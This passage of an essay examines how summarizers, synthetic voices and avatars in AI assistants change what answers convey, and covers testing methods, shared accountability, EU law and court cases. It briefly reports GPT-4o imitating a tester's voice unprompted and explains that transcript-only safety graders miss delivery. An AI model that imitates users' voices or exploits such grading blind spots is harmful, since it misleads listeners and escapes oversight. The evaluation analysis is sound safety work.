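$$T(r_1(t)) = T(r_2(t)) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(T(r_1(t))) = g(T(r_2(t)))$$

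A better grader doesn't help, because it receives the same transcript in both cases.

OpenAI acknowledged that the 2024 GPT-4o tests had this blind spot. It also noted that a garbled equation in its synthetic spoken questions could make the model seem to reason badly, and that the questions might not represent real users' intonation, background noise or interruptions.

OpenAI did check one property of the sound directly, which was whose voice the model used. During testing, GPT-4o had occasionally imitated the user, and in one recording it shouted "No!" and carried on in a voice like the tester's. The company added a classifier that compares the voice with an approved one and stops the output if they differ. In internal tests it caught every meaningful deviation, but it doesn't check whether the voice sounds sure or sarcastic. The product's filter for harmful content worked from transcripts,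 so it missed how the words sounded, as the tests had.

At the end, 65 outside testers held live conversations through the iPhone app and heard what users would hear. This was the closest thing to a test of the whole pipeline, but the testers' task was to explore for risks, and OpenAI did not report how often a reply's delivery misled them.

For its 2026 tests of GPT-Live, OpenAI picked difficult cases from users' recordings and added synthetic ones. On the recorded questions about self-harm, GPT-Live-1 scored 0.96 for safety, compared with 0.89 for the older voice mode. On emotional reliance it scored 0.82, down from 0.88, a difference OpenAI didn't find statistically significant. OpenAI doesn't say whether its graders heard or read the replies. This matters most for topics like self-harm, where a bored or cheerful voice could undermine supportive words.

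OpenAI ran these tests with GPT-Live delegating harder work to other models, as it does in the product. Its red-team testers, who try to provoke failures, worked without the product's outer safeguards, which can interrupt a reply or play a spoken safety message. Turning these safeguards off is a good way to test the model's training, but it doesn't show what people understand when a safeguard cuts off a reply, perhaps just before the reply would have stated an exception.

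In another evaluation, OpenAI asked people to compare the voices directly. They strongly preferred GPT-Live to the older voice mode, but the questions covered pleasantness and conversational flow, not what they had understood. These results predate GPT-Live-1.1, which reached developers in November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*Liberty Times*, 2026).

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) has a similar gap, with no score for what the tone of an answer conveys. It gives scores for reasoning about spoken questions (95.9%), carrying out spoken requests with software tools (90.8%) and handling long conversations (36.1%). It describes safety evaluations in general terms, and the safety policies it lists concern content, such as medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus.

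A later card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), does report a fault in delivery. The live translator's voice can change after a long pause, or stay the same when several people speak in quick succession. In a translated medical appointment, a listener could mistake the patient's guess for the doctor's opinion, and a transcript with the speakers' names added would not show the error.

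### Asking people what they understood

Testers need a statement of what the core model's answer was meant to convey to judge which of two renderings is wrong. The core model can write this statement along with its answer, as a list of points such as "don't stop today," "a rash is an exception," and "nothing here implies that stopping tomorrow is fine." Somebody should check the list, since it is also model output and may contain mistakes.

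A full test could then go like this:

1. Choose messages like those the product really delivers, and add some where a misunderstanding would be serious. For a summarizer, include sources with false claims, because a FaithGap won't appear on harmless text. Save the exact wording and the intended conclusions.
2. Render each message in two ways that differ in only one module. Make several recordings of each if the voice varies between attempts.
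3. Assign each participant one version at random, and give another group the plain text. If readers of the plain text make the same mistake, the wording is probably to blame.
4. Ask an open question first, such as "What should you do about the medication?" Leave "Would it be fine to stop tomorrow?" until later, because it can put the idea in someone's head.
5. Compare the answers with the intended conclusions, and then compare the groups.
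6. Change the modules together, in combinations that the product uses, and look for effects that the separate tests did not predict.

The test setup should match the product. In its guide *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), Singapore's AI safety institute advises evaluators to access a system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and connected services. For a voice assistant, that probably means playing the answer through a phone speaker, with subtitles only if most users have them.

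The guide suggests two ways to set a pass mark. Some failures are unacceptable however well the system does overall, so developers must fix them and test again. For other failures, evaluators can compare the system with an earlier version, a similar product or a person. Here, a recording that leaves out the exception for a rash could block a release on its own. Evaluators need a comparison to judge how well people understand the output, because some will misunderstand even the plain text.

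If testers check *n* independent recordings and all of them include the exception, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 3% for 100 recordings.

### When two harmless changes do harm together

Suppose a company wants to add a summarizer and switch to a faster voice. The core model's answer is "I don't think you should stop the medication today, unless you've come out in a rash. If you have, stop taking it and call your doctor." The summarizer shortens this to "Don't stop the medication today unless you have a rash." The new voice hurries through the ends of sentences.

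The company gives each of the four combinations to 200 people and asks them what someone with a rash should do. The invented numbers below show the percentage who understood that a rash changes the advice.

| | Old voice | New voice | Effect of the new voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 92% | 90% | −2 points |
| Summary | 89% | 61% | −28 points |
| **Effect of the summary** | **−3 points** | **−29 points** | |

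Tested separately, both changes look almost harmless. The summary costs three points and the new voice costs two, so a tester who simply adds these up would expect 87% for the combination. The actual figure is 61%. The *interaction* is the difference between the two:

$$I = 61 - 89 - 90 + 92 = -26 \text{ points}$$

The full answer explains the exception over two sentences, so people can miss a few hurried words and still understand it. The summary mentions the rash only once, at the end, where the new voice rushes. Each change therefore makes the other more likely to cause a misunderstanding.

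With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the interaction is about 5 points, so the interaction is unlikely to be due to chance. In Neumann and Singh's terms, each module amplifies the other's effect. An interaction in the other direction would mean that one module dampens the other's effect, as when a slow, careful voice makes up for a terse summary.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three summarizer prompts, five voices and four avatars make 60 combinations for each message. Testers can start with the combinations most users will get and with pairs they have reason to worry about, such as a summarizer that moves conditions to the end and a voice that rushes endings.

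### Replacing one module at a time

Once a test has found a misunderstanding, developers want to know which module to repair. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding out and tries it on image-captioning software with three components. A detector listed words for things in the image, a language model without access to the image used those words to write 500 possible captions, and a ranker chose the best one.

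The researchers paid crowd workers to correct the output of one component, such as the detector's list of words, for 1,000 images. They put the corrected output back into the system, ran the remaining components as usual, and had workers rate the final captions. This let them simulate a better component without building one.

| Component with corrected output | Satisfactory captions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
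| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 points |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 points |
| Ranker | 73.6% | 15.8 points |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 points |

Correcting the ranker helped more than correcting the detector, which the system's designers had expected to matter most. A developer who relied on intuition would have worked on the detector first.

The separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the joint gain of 29.1, so the averages show little sign of interactions, but individual captions do. In one case, the detector's list for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses wrongly included "computer". After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the detector's words for activities lowered the overall share of satisfactory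 captions from 57.8% to 57.1%.

In another case, the caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the image. The detector had output the word with low confidence, the language model had used it in an odd sentence, and the ranker had picked that sentence. Nushi and colleagues conclude that nobody can separate the three components' contributions to this error.

The medication example has the same problem in a simpler form. Restoring the full answer raises understanding from 61% to 90%, and restoring the old voice raises it to 89%. Because either repair removes nearly all of the harm, the experiment can't attribute the harm to a single module, and each module's maker could fairly say that its own change did little damage alone. In other cases neither repair works by itself, such as when the core model names the wrong word to stress and the voice would ignore the instruction anyway.

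Testers could apply this method to a composite pipeline by having a person write the summary, an actor record the sentence with the intended stress, and an animator correct the avatar's face. The method requires components whose outputs people can read and correct, so it suits a chain of modules but not a speech-native model. Testers can still compare a speech-native model's answer with an actor's recording of the same words, which shows how much the delivery matters but not which part of the model to change.

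### What panels and automatic judges miss

Testing with human listeners gives the best evidence of what people understand, but it is expensive. Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 on crowd workers for the full set of corrections, including $900 for the language model's captions. The medication example would need 800 people for a single message. A tester needs about 250 people in each of two groups to reliably detect a fall in understanding from 85% to 75%. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes around four times as many people in total, so companies will be tempted to skip the combined test.

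Panels can also be unrepresentative. A paid participant with no prescription may be less attentive than a patient, or more attentive if told that the study tests understanding. People who have answered one question about a hidden exception will look for exceptions in the next message, so each participant can judge only a few messages.

Singapore AISI considers human evaluation the most reliable method but hard to scale. Language models can judge open-ended answers much more cheaply, though they can be inconsistent between runs and may share biases with the system under test. An AI judge of speech can also rely on different cues than human listeners do, as in the sarcasm experiments.

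Even an unbiased judge can hide a real problem. Suppose an AI judge predicts whether a listener will understand the exception, and that it is right 80% of the time both for people who understand and for people who don't. Any true difference between groups then shrinks by a constant factor:

$$\text{measured difference} = (0.8 + 0.8 - 1) \times \text{true difference}$$

The 26-point interaction would appear as about 16 points, and a true difference of 5 points would appear as 3. If the judge is less accurate for one voice than for another, the results can also show a difference that doesn't exist.

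Developers can check whether the judge ignores delivery, its worst blind spot, by giving it pairs of recordings with identical words that people understood differently. If it scores both the same, it is in effect grading the transcript. The guide recommends combining methods. For a voice assistant, this might mean using a fixed rule to check every recording for the word "rash", an AI judge to screen for odd delivery, and a human panel to review new voices and risky messages.

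### The Washington Post's AI podcasts

Tests help only if a company acts on the results. In December 2025 the Washington Post launched "Your Personal Podcast" in its app. Users could choose the topics, length and hosts, and the product turned the paper's journalism into a script that synthetic voices read aloud. Errors could arise when the product summarized the articles or when it converted the script to speech.

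Within 48 hours, staff had found several errors. Tani (2025), in *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes*, reported mispronunciations, invented quotes, quotes attributed to the wrong person, and added commentary. In some cases the podcast presented a source's view as the newspaper's position. The synthetic hosts also said "um" and "uh" and left long pauses, as human podcasters do.

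Speech may have made the script's errors harder to notice. In a written article, quotation marks separate a source's words from the reporter's. A listener relies on phrases such as "the senator said" and on changes in the voice. If the script drops the phrase, the host appears to be giving their own opinion. The "ums" could add to this impression by making a generated script sound spontaneous, though nobody has reported testing this.

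Before the launch, the Post had testers rate the scripts as publishable or not. Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’* that between 68% and 84% failed over three rounds. These figures overstate the share with serious errors, because testers were told to fail a script when in doubt. Still, the company's review concluded that "further small prompt changes are unlikely to meaningfully improve outcomes" without adding risk. The product team recommended launching anyway, with a label warning of errors, and planned to work through the remaining problems with the newsroom.

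A spokesperson defended this as the normal way to develop a digital product and pointed out that the podcast carried a beta label. That policy is reasonable for a feature that sometimes crashes, but it works less well for an invented quote, because listeners can't tell from the label which sentence is false and may repeat it to others.

The failure rates Tani reported cover only the scripts, so they can't include the mispronunciations, which arose when a voice read them aloud. The rates also don't show how many listeners mistook a source's opinion for the Post's. The company could have measured that by playing people an episode and asking whose opinion they had heard.

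## Who is accountable for added meaning

A listener who hears an opinion in the Washington Post's podcast may not know whose opinion it is, because several people can have different roles in one spoken sentence. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished three of these roles in his 1979 essay "Footing". The *animator* produces the sound, the *author* chooses the ideas and words, and the *principal* is the person or organization whose position the words establish. When a press officer reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a minister, the press officer is the animator, the speechwriter is the author and the minister is the principal.

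*Interactive Footing* (2007) applies these roles to a conversation in which a woman named Ann tells a story and quotes her husband, Don. Ann says Don's words aloud, but in telling the story she holds him accountable for them.

In a composite pipeline, the text-to-speech module looks like the animator and the core model looks like the author. The deployer, the company that offers the finished product to users, looks like the principal. For example, when a bank's assistant says that a transfer should arrive by Friday, customers take this as the bank's position.

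But the animator also does some of the author's work. What "You should only take the white tablets in the morning" claims depends on which word is stressed, and the TTS module places the stress. A summarizer goes further by writing new words. Ann also takes a stance toward Don's words as she quotes them, but her listeners know that two people are involved. Someone using an assistant hears one voice and can't separate the text from the delivery. With a speech-native model, the animator and the author are the same system.

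### Can software assert anything?

Some philosophers would deny that any of these components says anything, because they think an assertion requires an intention to communicate, or at least a speaker who can answer for it. *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (Nickel, 2013) takes a middle position. It uses the term *speech actant* for any original source of a message, human or not, as opposed to a medium that only transmits one. To qualify, a system has to generate the message's content and force through its own inferences and language processing, deliver the message actively, and be responsive to relevance and evidence at least most of the time.

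The last condition is that its messages could be insincere. Nickel's example is a coffee retailer that pays engineers to make a navigation system misstate the fastest route so that drivers pass its shops. A company would be doing much the same if it tuned a voice to sound more certain than its answers in order to sell more.

Nickel classed summarizers and machine translators as mere media. That was reasonable in 2013, when summarizers mostly extracted whole sentences from their sources. The classification doesn't fit a modern summarizer that assigns an ambiguous "she" to the nurse or reverses a claim about infant sleep, because both changes go beyond the source. Text-to-speech modules are harder to classify. They add no words, but a firm delivery can change an utterance's *force* (what it is used to do), turning an estimate into something close to a promise.

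Being an author doesn't make a system responsible. Nickel considers it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise, and instead proposes treating its output as *proxy speech*. Suppose Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to buy flour and lets her choose the brand. Bart is accountable for the purchase even though Lisa does the talking. In the same way, law or convention can make the deployer accountable for its software's output.

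*What Might Machines Mean?* also treats artificial speakers as proxies, but for their human creators. It prefers this account to "quasi-assertion", a term for machine statements that resemble assertions but don't fully qualify. Whether the proxy speaks for its deployer or its creators matters in a pipeline, because the creators of the text, the voice and the face may work for three different companies. Nickel's example has only one proxy. If Lisa asked a neighbor to pass on the order, and the neighbor doubled it, Bart could reasonably ask why he should pay for the neighbor's mistake.

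### Many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described *the problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, where teams build software partly from components that others have made.

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that AI services make the problem worse. A company that uses one sends data to a system that another company runs, controls and can change, rather than installing a finished part. If a vendor updates its voice overnight, a bank's assistant may sound more certain even though nobody at the bank has changed anything.

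Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a mechanism in which someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a court or regulator, that can impose consequences. This works only if the right party appears before the forum. One obstacle is what they call the *accountability horizon*, the point beyond which a company can't see what others in the chain are doing. *Position is Power* (2025) gives an example in which each company in a chain can add its own prompt to a language model, often without the others knowing. In a composite pipeline, the core model's provider may not know which voice will read the text, and the voice vendor may not know what the user asked.

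Companies can also use this confusion to protect themselves. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which the company selling a product blames the model and the model's provider blames the way the company integrated it. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) warns that companies may take responsibility only for the components they control and ignore harm elsewhere. When a module adds meaning, both companies may even be telling the truth. For example, the text can include a caveat and the voice can pronounce every word, but the listener can still misunderstand.

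### Four answers to one case

Suppose a pharmacy chain offers a voice assistant, with a language model from one company and a voice from another. The chain chose the voice's "authoritative" style. A customer asks about taking two medicines together, and the model writes, "It's probably fine, but I'm not certain, so check with a pharmacist first." The voice reads the first three words slowly and firmly, then reads the rest quickly. The customer takes both medicines and ends up in the hospital. Assume the written answer was reasonable and most people who read it would have called a pharmacist.

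The deployer, here the pharmacy chain, chose the model, the voice and the style, and the customer trusted its name. It can also hear the finished answers before customers do. Holding it responsible gives an injured person one obvious company to pursue. The law could go further and impose *strict liability*, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. Jotwell's review of the paper by Cobbe and colleagues notes that the many-hands problem has already prompted arguments for strict liability.

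Cobbe and colleagues object to giving duties to companies that can't carry them out. Companies that buy AI services are often small, with no access to the provider's systems and little power to negotiate. They argued that the EU's original proposal for the AI Act could have made such a company answer for training and testing it had no part in, while the actual developer had no obligations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that recording a downstream company as a system's owner doesn't by itself make it responsible for layers it can't control.

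This objection is more persuasive for biased training data than for a rushed caveat. The pharmacy chain can't inspect how the vendor trained the voice, but it can listen to a hundred answers.

**The module's provider.** The vendor's voice obscured the caveat, and only the vendor can retrain it. Retraining would also help every other company that uses the voice, whereas the pharmacy chain can only switch to another one. But the same delivery would do no harm in a pizza order. The vendor's system received only the sentence, without the conversation, and the pharmacy chain asked for an authoritative style. Holding the vendor fully responsible would require it to foresee every use of its voice. The vendor's defense is weaker if it advertises the voice for health care, or knows that the style obscures caveats and doesn't tell its customers.

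**The core model's provider** bears some responsibility. The model could have written, "Ask a pharmacist before you take these together," which a voice is less likely to distort, and the provider presumably knows that many products read the model's text aloud. Still, the words were accurate, and a model that worded every answer for the worst possible voice would be blunter than readers need. The provider's share of responsibility should grow if the prompt states that a voice will read the answer, because the model then has the information it needs to adapt.

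*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes sharing responsibility among the parties according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while keeping the regulated user of the AI primarily responsible. This approach seems to fit the case best because each company controlled something that mattered and could foresee part of the risk.

Each company's share of the responsibility is harder to work out. A natural measure is the amount of harm that would disappear if that company had acted differently, but these amounts can add up to more than the total harm. In the earlier invented test, the summarizer and the hurried voice together lowered understanding of the caveat by 31 points. Restoring only the old voice would recover 28 points and restoring only the full answer would recover 29, for a total of 57.

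The *Shapley value*, from game theory, avoids this double counting. It averages the effect of each change over every order in which the company could have made the changes. The new voice costs 2 points if it comes first and 28 if it comes second, while the summarizer costs 3 or 29:

$$\text{voice} = \frac{2+28}{2} = 15, \qquad \text{summarizer} = \frac{3+29}{2} = 16$$

The shares now add up to 31. They measure causal contribution rather than blame, since the calculation would give the same result if the vendor had warned the company about rushed endings and the company had ignored the warning.

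Shared responsibility is also hard on the person in the hospital, who can't run an experiment and may face three companies that blame each other. The usual legal remedy is *joint and several liability*, which lets the injured person recover the full amount from any of the responsible companies and leaves the companies to settle the shares among themselves. Here the customer could claim against the pharmacy chain, which could recover money from the vendor if the vendor had concealed a known fault. This keeps the main advantage of holding the deployer accountable and still gives the other companies a reason to be careful. It works less well if the deployer is too small to pay the customer or to sue the vendor.

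### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act uses some of these terms differently. A "provider" is, roughly, a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name. A "deployer" uses an AI system in its work. The pharmacy chain could therefore be a provider under the Act.

Article 25 allocates duties along the supply chain, but mostly for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. A company takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

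- puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies can divide the duties differently by contract
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The last of these could apply if the pharmacy chain took a general-purpose assistant and sold it as a tool for making treatment decisions. The original provider would then have to provide technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failures. It has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, so a model's provider could avoid it through its terms of use.

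Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. A voice vendor would normally have to sign one. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect in July, spelled out the duty to cooperate and made breaches of these rules punishable by fines. It also postponed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The later date applies to the pharmacy's assistant if it counts as a medical device that an outside body must assess. If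 it's only a general information service, Article 25 may never apply to it. The Act provides for fines, not compensation, so the customer in the hospital would have to claim compensation under another law.

### Product liability

That law may be the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. Software, including AI, counts as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

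The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. When several companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable. A company can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person, but a manufacturer can agree not to seek the money back from a small software supplier.

Courts will judge whether a product is defective by the safety that people are entitled to expect. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists factors for courts to consider, including the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. This factor is relevant to pipelines that combine modules, because a voice that rushes the ends of sentences may be safe when it reads full answers but unsafe when it reads terse summaries.

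ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that, under the directive, a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money they lose. The pharmacy's customer could therefore claim for an injury, but someone who missed a rent payment because a bank's assistant sounded certain about Friday could not claim for the loss.

A bigger obstacle is that the directive doesn't treat information as a product. Under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column about treating pain with grated horseradish. The printed instructions were to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed them and had a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled in 2021 that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

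The pharmacy chain could argue that its assistant also only gave information. The customer could reply that the information was fine but the software failed to deliver it properly. Product liability may therefore fit added meaning more easily than it fits bad advice from the core model, though courts could decide otherwise.

Some countries may also implement the directive late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the Austrian government had not yet sent its bill to parliament. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law puts it into effect, so people injured in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

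The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue AI companies for harm caused by their carelessness, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, including how to assign responsibility along the chain. The Parliament has not agreed on a replacement. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reported in October that lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

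### Court rulings on chatbots and AI summaries

Nickel imagined an airline that disowned a deal because its ticketing software had used outdated prices. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided a similar case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt read in a reply from Air Canada's chatbot that he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterward. Another page on the airline's website ruled this out. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, which it said in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

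The tribunal also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the website against another. The same reasoning might apply to an assistant whose subtitles include a caveat that its voice obscures. But the decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned incorrect wording, not how the words were delivered. The tribunal also did not need to divide responsibility between Air Canada and whoever built the chatbot.

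In the defamation case *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and it falsely described the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, finding that Walters had not proved fault or damages. It also found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, given OpenAI's warnings about errors and the signs the journalist had seen that the summary was wrong. That reasoning could be harder to apply to output spoken in a confident voice, since a listener may not see a warning.

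In September 2025 a court in Hamburg issued a preliminary order against xAI after its chatbot Grok posted a false claim about how the campaign group Campact was funded. The court treated the claim as xAI's own because the company ran the account that published it. In Goffman's terms, the company was the principal even though nobody there had written the sentence.

*Law at the Speed of AI* describes a broader, ongoing US case, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, as a test of whether existing laws can hold companies accountable for what their models and agents do.

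### When tone or presentation makes a statement defamatory

Long before AI assistants, courts accepted that presentation can make harmless words defamatory. The closest match to an avatar's smirk is an English case, *McAlpine v. Bercow*. In 2012, amid false rumors linking a politician to child abuse, Sally Bercow tweeted, "Why is Lord McAlpine trending? \*Innocent face\*". The High Court ruled in 2013 that the last two words worked like a stage direction, inviting readers to imagine an insincere expression, and so turned the question into an accusation. An avatar could show that expression even if the text didn't mention it.

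A picture can add a defamatory meaning to the words it accompanies. In *Clark v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1982), a documentary showed Ruby Clark walking down a street while the narrator discussed prostitution. The narration didn't name Clark, but a US appeals court held that a jury could find the combination defamatory. ABC had chosen both the words and the footage, whereas in a system built by two companies, one company's model could write an accurate sentence and the other's module could add the damaging image.

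Courts have disagreed about whether a headline can be defamatory if the full article is not. In 1995 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a claim over a headline and photographs because the article beneath them made the truth clear, even though some readers would not have read it. In 1998, in *Kaelin v. Globe Communications*, a US appeals court let a claim go ahead over a headline on a magazine's cover, although the article inside was not defamatory. An AI summary on a lock screen looks more like the magazine cover, since the full text is somewhere else.

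In each of these cases, people had chosen the presentation, but when an avatar selects its expressions at random, nobody has chosen a particular smirk. English courts ask mainly what a reasonable reader would understand, so an accidental smirk could still contribute to a defamatory meaning. In the United States, the person defamed generally has to prove at least negligence, and the case might then depend on whether the deployer should have tested the avatar.

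### Logs, contracts and labels

None of these legal rules is much use if nobody can establish what happened. For a chain of modules, a company can save what went into and came out of each one. A record of the pharmacy's answer might look like this:

```text
Core model text   It's probably fine, but I'm not certain, so check
                  with a pharmacist first.
Summarizer        Not used
Voice             Vendor's voice 12, version of 3 November 2026
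Style             "Authoritative", set by the pharmacy chain
Audio             Saved file, 5.1 seconds
Playback          Completed; subtitles off
```

The audio file is essential, because many voices read the same text differently each time and a vendor may retire the version that a customer heard. At 24 kilobits per second, a million ten-second answers take up only about 30 gigabytes. Privacy is a more serious concern than storage, since the files would contain people's medical questions and should not stay on a server forever.

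For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require deployers to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but only the logs they control. If the voice vendor holds the record of how its system processed the sentence, the pharmacy chain needs a contract to get it. The product liability directive gives companies another reason to keep records. If a court orders a company to disclose relevant evidence and it doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

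Contracts can also state what a module may change. The pharmacy chain might allow a summarizer to cut greetings and repetition but not doses, negations, conditions or expressions of doubt. It might require the voice vendor to disclose known problems with how its voices deliver caveats and to give notice before changing a voice. The companies could also agree who pays if one of them breaks these terms. Specific terms are easier to enforce than a rule such as "preserve the meaning" because a tester can check, for example, whether every "unless" in the source has a counterpart in the summary.

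Small companies may struggle to get such terms because, as Cobbe and colleagues note, large AI providers tend to offer standard, non-negotiable contracts. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for high-risk systems, which could help.

The EU's main labeling rule doesn't address added meaning. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, audio, images and video in a form that software can read. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The mark shows that AI generated the content. In a composite pipeline, AI also generated the original answer, so a faithful summary and one that reverses it would carry the same mark.

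An exception covers systems that don't substantially alter the deployer's input or its meaning. A company that relies on this exception for its summarizer is in effect claiming that the summaries are faithful, and a regulator could ask for evidence.

A more useful label would describe the change. On the watch, the medication message could read "Don't stop today. Exception: open", which fits the 40-character limit and sends someone with a rash to the full answer. A voice could say "Here's the short version" before a summary. Companies may be tempted to use labels to shift responsibility to the user, as general warnings that AI can make mistakes tend to do. A label that identifies the missing exception is fairer because the user can act on it.
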